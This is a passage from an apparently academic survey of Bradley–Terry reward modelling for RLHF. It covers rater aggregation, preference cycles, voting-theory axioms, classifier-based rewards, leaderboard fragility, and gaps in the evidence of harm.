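Even if we knew how much weight each rater gives each quality, we would still have to choose how to combine those weights. Taking a plain average of the quality scores is also a choice. One version of Zhang and colleagues' model does this with all its quality scores, so verbosity counts as much as correctness.

Averaging rewards across raters gives careful raters more influence than hurried ones, because Bradley–Terry measures the strength of a preference by how reliably a rater acts on it. Suppose two groups of equal size care equally about an issue but want opposite things. If the careful group's rewards favour A by 2 and the hurried group's favour B by 0.5, the average favours A by 0.75.

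Different rules can also pick different winners. Suppose 70% of users care mainly about helpfulness and 30% mainly about avoiding harm, and they score three answers to a medical question as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness group | Harm-avoidance group | Average | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Instructions with warnings | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

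An answer's largest loss is how far it falls below a group's favourite answer, measured for the group that loses more. Full instructions have the highest average, but the largest loss is smallest for instructions with warnings. If we ignore the KL penalty that both add, Shirali and colleagues would choose by the average, and Chidambaram and colleagues would choose by the largest loss.

Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for a weighted average. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards changes none of its choices, but it can change which group is worst off under a given answer. A rule that maximises the worst-off group's reward can therefore give different results for the same data. This argument doesn't rule out minimising the largest loss, where a group's loss is the difference in reward between its favourite answer and the given one, because the constant cancels in that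 difference. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Some disagreements between raters shouldn't lead to a compromise. If 30% of raters prefer an answer because they missed a false claim about a drug, the developer should correct the labels rather than give those raters 30% of the influence. Someone has to check the claim to find these cases, because a rater can miss it every time the comparison is repeated.

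## What the fitted reward contains when the assumptions fail

Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives every answer a score even when no set of scores could have produced the votes, and the scores alone don't show that the fit is poor. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank answers by Borda count. The gaps between scores depend on how the fit distributes its errors across pairs, and so does the ranking when raters compare some pairs more often than others.

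### The nearest set of scores

Suppose raters' log odds on a pair are $\ell$ and the fitted score gap is $d$. The pair's extra loss is the amount by which its average loss exceeds that of a model that knows the true probability. It is zero when $d=\ell$. For votes near an even split,

$$\text{extra loss}\approx\tfrac18(\ell-d)^2$$

The one eighth is half of one quarter, which is the curvature of the logistic loss when the two sides are level. Fitting Bradley–Terry to close votes is therefore a weighted least-squares problem. The fitted scores minimise

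$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}\rho_{AB}\big(\ell_{AB}-(s_A-s_B)\big)^2$$

where $\rho_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons that involve A and B. Xing proves that the fitted scores approach this solution as the log odds shrink, with an error proportional to their cube.

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores is geometrically a projection. The lists of log odds that scores can produce form a flat surface inside the space of all possible lists, and the fit is the point on that surface nearest to the log odds observed in the votes. The difference between the observed and fitted log odds is the cyclic part of the preferences, which no scores can represent.

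### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Discarding the cyclic part can change the ranking. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and most raters choose the better answer in every pair. But C's flaws are obvious next to B and hard to notice next to A. Measured in some small unit, the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for A over C and 5 for B over C.

With equal numbers of votes on each pair and $s_C=0$, the fit minimises

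$$(s_A-s_B-1)^2+(s_A-1)^2+(s_B-5)^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $2s_A-s_B=2$ and $2s_B-s_A=4$, so $s_A=8/3$ and $s_B=10/3$. The fit ranks B above A, although A is better and most raters prefer it. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 5, and the fit subtracts a third of that sum, 1.67, from each step. This turns A's lead of 1 over B into a deficit of 0.67.

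The reversal also occurs with larger log odds. If the unit is 0.4, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The exact fit scores B 0.12 above A and predicts that raters prefer B to A 53% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the next training stage would more than triple the odds of writing B over A.

This can't happen if raters satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and compare all pairs equally often. An answer that beats another then does at least as well against every third answer, so it has the higher Borda count. The earlier example of 70%, 70% and 75% satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, and its fitted scores are in the right order. Xing's raters violated it because they chose A over C only 60% of the time but B over C 88% of the time. The language-model raters in Chawla and colleagues' study also violated it on most tasks,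 but by less on average.

### The ranking depends on which pairs raters see

The scores depend on which pairs are compared, even with unlimited votes from the same raters. The table shows the results of applying the least-squares fit to Xing's log odds.

| Pairs compared | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0 |
| A–B half the time, the other two a quarter each | 3 | 3 | 0 |
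| Only A–B and B–C | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Only A–C and B–C | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Only A–B and A–C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last three designs contain no loop, so the scores match the votes perfectly and the developer sees no sign of a problem. Yet the scores rank B first in one design, rank A first with B a close second in another, and can't distinguish B from C in the third.

In RLHF, a language model writes the answers, so the pairs that raters compare depend on the model. If developers train the model and then collect comparisons of its new answers, the fitted reward scores can shift even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

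### The price of the cyclic part

The one-eighth rule also gives the loss from forcing the votes into scores. Xing proves that, for small log odds, the best scores lose one eighth of the squared size of the cyclic part per comparison, averaged over pairs weighted by their share of the votes. In the reversal example with a unit of 0.4, the cyclic part is 0.67 on each pair, so the rule gives a loss of 0.056 nats, or 0.080 bits. The exact loss is 0.060 bits.

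On the Arena votes, the rule predicts a loss of 0.0038 bits per comparison, close to the actual 0.0034, even though some log odds were as large as 1.8. After Xing's correction for noise, 0.0013 bits remain, which neither more votes nor a larger network could recover as long as each model has a single score.

The Arena loss is far smaller than the loss in the reversal example. The typical error of about two percentage points would reverse only pairs on which raters are almost evenly split, though a few pairs could have larger errors.

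### Richer features expose more disagreement

A reward model can give two answers different scores only if its network represents them differently. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this fact to split the extra loss exactly into two parts:

$$L(r)-L^*=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

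$L^*$ is the loss of a model that predicts every vote share $\bar p$ exactly, $\tilde p$ is the average vote share over all pairs that have the same features in the network, and $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. The first part, the embedding loss, is the information lost when the network gives different answers the same features. The second part, the agreement cost, is the misfit that remains because no set of scores reproduces the preferences that the features can express.

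In their example, raters prefer answer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each two thirds of the time. Two yes-or-no features describe the answers as (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A network that uses only the first feature gives answers 1 and 3 the same score. Every vote share is one half when averaged over the pairs this network can't distinguish, so equal scores fit those averages perfectly and all the extra loss is embedding loss. A network that uses both features distinguishes all three answers, but the log odds around the loop sum to $3\ln2=2.08$. The best scores are still equal, and all the extra loss is agreement cost. The extra loss in both cases is 0.082 bits per comparison of two different answers.

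Dong and colleagues prove a general lower bound, provided the reward gaps stay within limits set by the vote shares:

$$L(r)-L^*\ \ge\ 2e+\tfrac12\ell_\delta^2\,P_\delta$$

Here $e$ is the mean squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p$. $P_\delta$ is the probability, computed with less weight on lopsided votes, that three random answers form a cycle in which every majority is at least $\tfrac12+\delta$. The log odds of such a majority is $\ell_\delta$. As features become richer, $e$ can't rise. $P_\delta$ may go up or down, but a lower bound on it can't fall, because the network can distinguish more of the answers that form cycles.

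They conclude that a medium number of features may be best, but this doesn't follow for an ordinary reward model with no limit on its scores, because the network can ignore extra features. If the richer features preserve every distinction the coarser ones make, as the theory assumes, using them can't raise the lowest achievable loss on the same comparisons.

The experiments used artificial preferences and three real datasets: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and human judgements from MT-Bench. As dimensions were added, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. With nested features, any rise in the total must come from how the scores were fitted, for example because fitting stopped before reaching the best solution. None of the experiments trained a language model, so they show where the loss comes from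 but not whether richer features produce worse answers.

Dong and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which they refitted the reward and then shifted the mix of answers towards high scores. The total extra loss rose. But their update has nothing like RLHF's KL penalty, which pulls the mix back towards the starting model, so the result may not apply to RLHF.

### Conditions from voting theory

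Voting theorists judge a rule by conditions that seem hard to reject. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a simple case where Bradley–Terry violates one of these conditions. Two people rank colours in the order red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the favourite of three of the five people, but red has the higher Borda count, so the fitted scores put red first.

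Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study two conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers A to B, the reward ranks A above B.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the reward reproduces it.

They consider rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features, as in the last layer of a reward model when the rest of the network stays unchanged. For such rewards, they prove that Bradley–Terry can violate both conditions, even when raters compare all pairs equally often. Any other method that minimises a convex loss of the usual kind can violate them too.

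A Bradley–Terry fit can contradict a unanimous vote. In one construction, answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ have feature values of (2,1), (1,1) and (0,0). A majority of raters ranks them in that order and a minority in reverse. Each answer also has a near-copy, and the copy of $c$ is slightly lower on the first feature and higher on the second by an even smaller amount. Every rater prefers this copy to $c$, the majority because they value the second feature highly and the minority because they dislike the first. The fit puts a positive weight on the first feature, which separates $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a weight close to zero on the second, so it scores the copy below $c$. The unanimous vote hardly affects the loss because the copy and $c$ differ so little.

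Fitting a separate score for each answer avoids this problem, because the scores then rank answers by Borda count, which respects unanimous preferences. To better reflect majority preferences, developers can replace all the votes on each pair with one label for the majority's choice. The fitted scores then rank answers by how many rivals they beat, which is called the Copeland rule.

| Method | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
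|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, separate scores | Yes | No |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted features | No | No |
| Majority labels, separate scores | Yes | Yes |
| Majority labels, weighted features | No | Yes |

For weighted features, Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majority choices can guarantee Pareto optimality. They propose a more elaborate version of the Copeland rule that respects unanimous preferences and satisfies both conditions. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed in 2026 that suitably reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can also enforce both conditions.

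Majority labels treat a 51% majority and a 99% majority alike. In the earlier example about college advice, 59% of users prefer an answer that doesn't mention the Pell Grant. A majority label would record that split as unanimous and erase the minority's much stronger preference.

### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well despite violating these conditions. They attribute this to developers usually paying for only one label per comparison. They prove that if exactly one rater labels each pair of answers, Bradley–Terry with a separate score for each answer satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks first any answer that beats all the others. It can still violate Pareto optimality, because three labels that form a cycle give all three answers the same score.

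The theorem is correct, but the "majority" on each pair is a single label. In Xing's example, the population's majorities are 60%, 60% and 88%, so one label per pair would match all three only 32% of the time. For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked several answers to the same prompt, so a fit to that prompt alone would reproduce that contractor's ranking, whether or not other people shared it.

Real reward models learn from many prompts at once, so one label on each of a thousand similar comparisons affects the network much as a thousand votes on one comparison would. The pooled vote shares then matter again, and the one-label assumption doesn't rule out the Borda result. Xiao and colleagues describe the good behaviour under this assumption as largely incidental, and recommend majority labels when several raters judge each pair.

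### When only the order matters

Bradley–Terry's exact probabilities may matter less than these results suggest. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that a reward only has to put answers in the right order, a property it calls order consistency. For example, the best of three answers is the same whether their rewards are 2, 1.9 and 0 or 2, 1 and 0.

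This defence works for a developer who samples many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. It is weaker for RLHF with a KL penalty, where the size of the reward gaps matters. With $\beta=0.1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of writing the better answer by about 22,000, but a gap of 0.1 multiplies them by only 2.7.

Sun, Shen and Ton assume that raters are more likely to choose the better answer when the true gap is larger, without specifying a logistic curve. Several violations described earlier break even this weaker assumption. In Xing's example, A leads B by the same true amount as B leads C, but raters notice the second gap far more often. Trade-offs between qualities and conflicting groups of raters can also break the assumption.

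The guarantee also needs unusually clean labels, because it applies only if the reward's order agrees with the labels more than 85% of the time. InstructGPT's reward models agreed with the labels only 72.4% of the time, so the guarantee is of little use for data like InstructGPT's, though a reward fitted to such data could still rank answers well.

### Learning from sparse comparisons

Sun, Shen and Ton also address a basic puzzle about reward models. Estimating separate scores for $N$ answers from random pairs takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. A reward dataset typically has only $N/2$, because each answer appears once. A network can cope because answers with similar features share information. If choices follow Bradley–Terry and the true reward varies smoothly with the features, they prove that a network's predictions converge to the true probabilities. Apart from logarithmic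 factors, the bound on the error shrinks as

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)k}{(1+\alpha)k+d}}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $k$ measures how smooth the reward is, $\alpha$ measures how rare near-certain preferences are, and $d$ is the number of features.

With $k=2$, $\alpha=1$ and four features, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. With 2,000 features, it takes about $2^{501}$ times as many. The theorem shows that the method can work in principle, but it can't explain why reward models learn from realistic amounts of data. It also assumes that a true score exists, so its guarantee doesn't apply when raters' choices don't fit one.

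### Plain classifiers as reward models

If the reward only has to rank answers, a simpler model may be enough. Sun, Shen and Ton propose splitting each comparison into two examples, one answer labelled "won" and the other "lost", and training an ordinary classifier on them. Each example leaves out the competing answer. The reward is the classifier's log odds that an answer won, and developers can build the classifier with standard tools such as decision trees.

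The classifier estimates how often an answer beats its rivals, which is the Borda count. In Xing's example it therefore wrongly ranks B above A, as Bradley–Terry does, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. Using a classifier removes the assumption of a logistic curve, but the scores still depend on which rivals appear in the data.

The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reports more than 12,000 training runs. Six language models answered prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. An existing reward model replaced the human raters, with random errors in 5% to 38% of the labels. Sun, Shen and Ton used each trained reward to pick the best of 500 answers, then scored the chosen answer with the reward model that had supplied the labels.

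Classifiers were generally more accurate than Bradley–Terry and lost less accuracy as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With the noise held constant, classifiers were more accurate at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Raters disagree on more than a quarter of comparisons in the InstructGPT data, so the noisier settings may be more realistic.

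Comparing answers to different prompts also improved the rewards substantially, especially when answers to the same prompt were similar in quality. Random pairs from different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so the simulated rater made fewer mistakes. Such comparisons could also determine the relative level of rewards on different prompts, which comparisons within a prompt leave undetermined. But people may find it hard to say whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation, and the simulation did not include this difficulty.

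All the simulated raters followed one fixed score with added noise, so the experiments test how well each method handles mistakes, but not how it handles cycles, context effects, drift or conflicting groups. They also select answers from existing language models without training a new one.

### Near-certain preferences

Bradley–Terry can be very sensitive to small errors on lopsided pairs. The model computes the probability of preferring A to B from the probabilities on A against C and C against B. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example in which raters prefer A to C 99% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. The model then predicts that they prefer A to B 67% of the time. If one trained model learns 98.01% for A over C and another learns 99.99%, with C over B unchanged, their predictions for A over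 B are 50% and 99.5%. (The paper prints 96% for the second figure, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

The loss does little to prevent such errors. If raters prefer one answer 99% of the time, predicting 98% adds about 0.003 to the average loss on that pair but shrinks the score gap by 0.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the next stage turns that difference into a roughly 1,000-fold change in the odds of writing one answer over the other.

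Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth model based on score differences has this weakness when preferences are close to certain. For Bradley–Terry, they calculate that a small error in one of the two known probabilities more than doubles in the third for about 7% of all combinations of the known probabilities, and grows more than tenfold for 0.3%. The problem is rare if preferences are spread evenly over these combinations, but it matters for comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, such as a safe answer against a dangerous one. The analysis concerns the formula, so it doesn't measure how often trained networks make such errors.

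### A handful of votes

Leaderboards can also be fragile because a few votes can decide the ranking. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They estimated each vote's influence with a linear approximation, removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena.

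Huang, Shen and colleagues removed the most damaging votes they could find, so losing the same number at random would rarely change the ranking. They refit the model after removing the votes, so every change in ranking they report is real, though their search can miss others. The rankings from MT-Bench were more robust, which they attribute to its expert raters and carefully designed prompts. Rankings based on human votes weren't systematically more or less fragile than those based on language-model raters.

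When two language models have close scores, a few votes can change which one ranks higher, even if Bradley–Terry describes the voters perfectly. The finding is therefore a reason not to read much into narrow leads, rather than evidence against Bradley–Terry's assumptions. It also concerns only a few dozen or a few hundred scores, each for a whole language model. A reward model shares its parameters across all answers, so the finding doesn't show how many labels it would take to change its ranking of two answers.

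### How far the harm has been shown

Mathematical examples show that a fitted reward can rank answers wrongly, and several experiments have found errors in reward models. The clearest case with human labels is Siththaranjan and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF, where a reward model trained on labels collected under conflicting instructions was more vulnerable to jailbreaks than one trained on harmlessness labels alone. They tested only the reward models' scores, not the answers of a language model trained on them.

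Son and colleagues, who studied drift, and Shirali and colleagues, who studied conflicting groups, trained language models on labels that break the assumptions, but they used simulated raters. Both tests measured how well the model's implicit reward agreed with the target preferences. Poor agreement is closer to real harm than a misranked triple is, but it doesn't show how much worse the model's written answers were.

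Zhang et al. and Huang, Li et al. compared the answers models wrote after training with and without a way to represent cyclic preferences, but nobody had shown that the raters' choices in their data contained cycles. None of these studies starts from a violation measured in human labels, trains a language model on those labels and has people judge how much the violation worsened the model's answers.

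Such an experiment could begin with a few hundred prompts and enough votes per pair to find pairs that the fitted scores rank differently from the majority of raters. Developers could then train one language model on the Bradley–Terry reward and another on majority labels, and ask new raters to compare the two models' answers. Where the scores and the majority disagree because of hidden flaws, the new raters would also need more time or a fact-checking tool. Otherwise they would probably miss the same flaws as the original raters.
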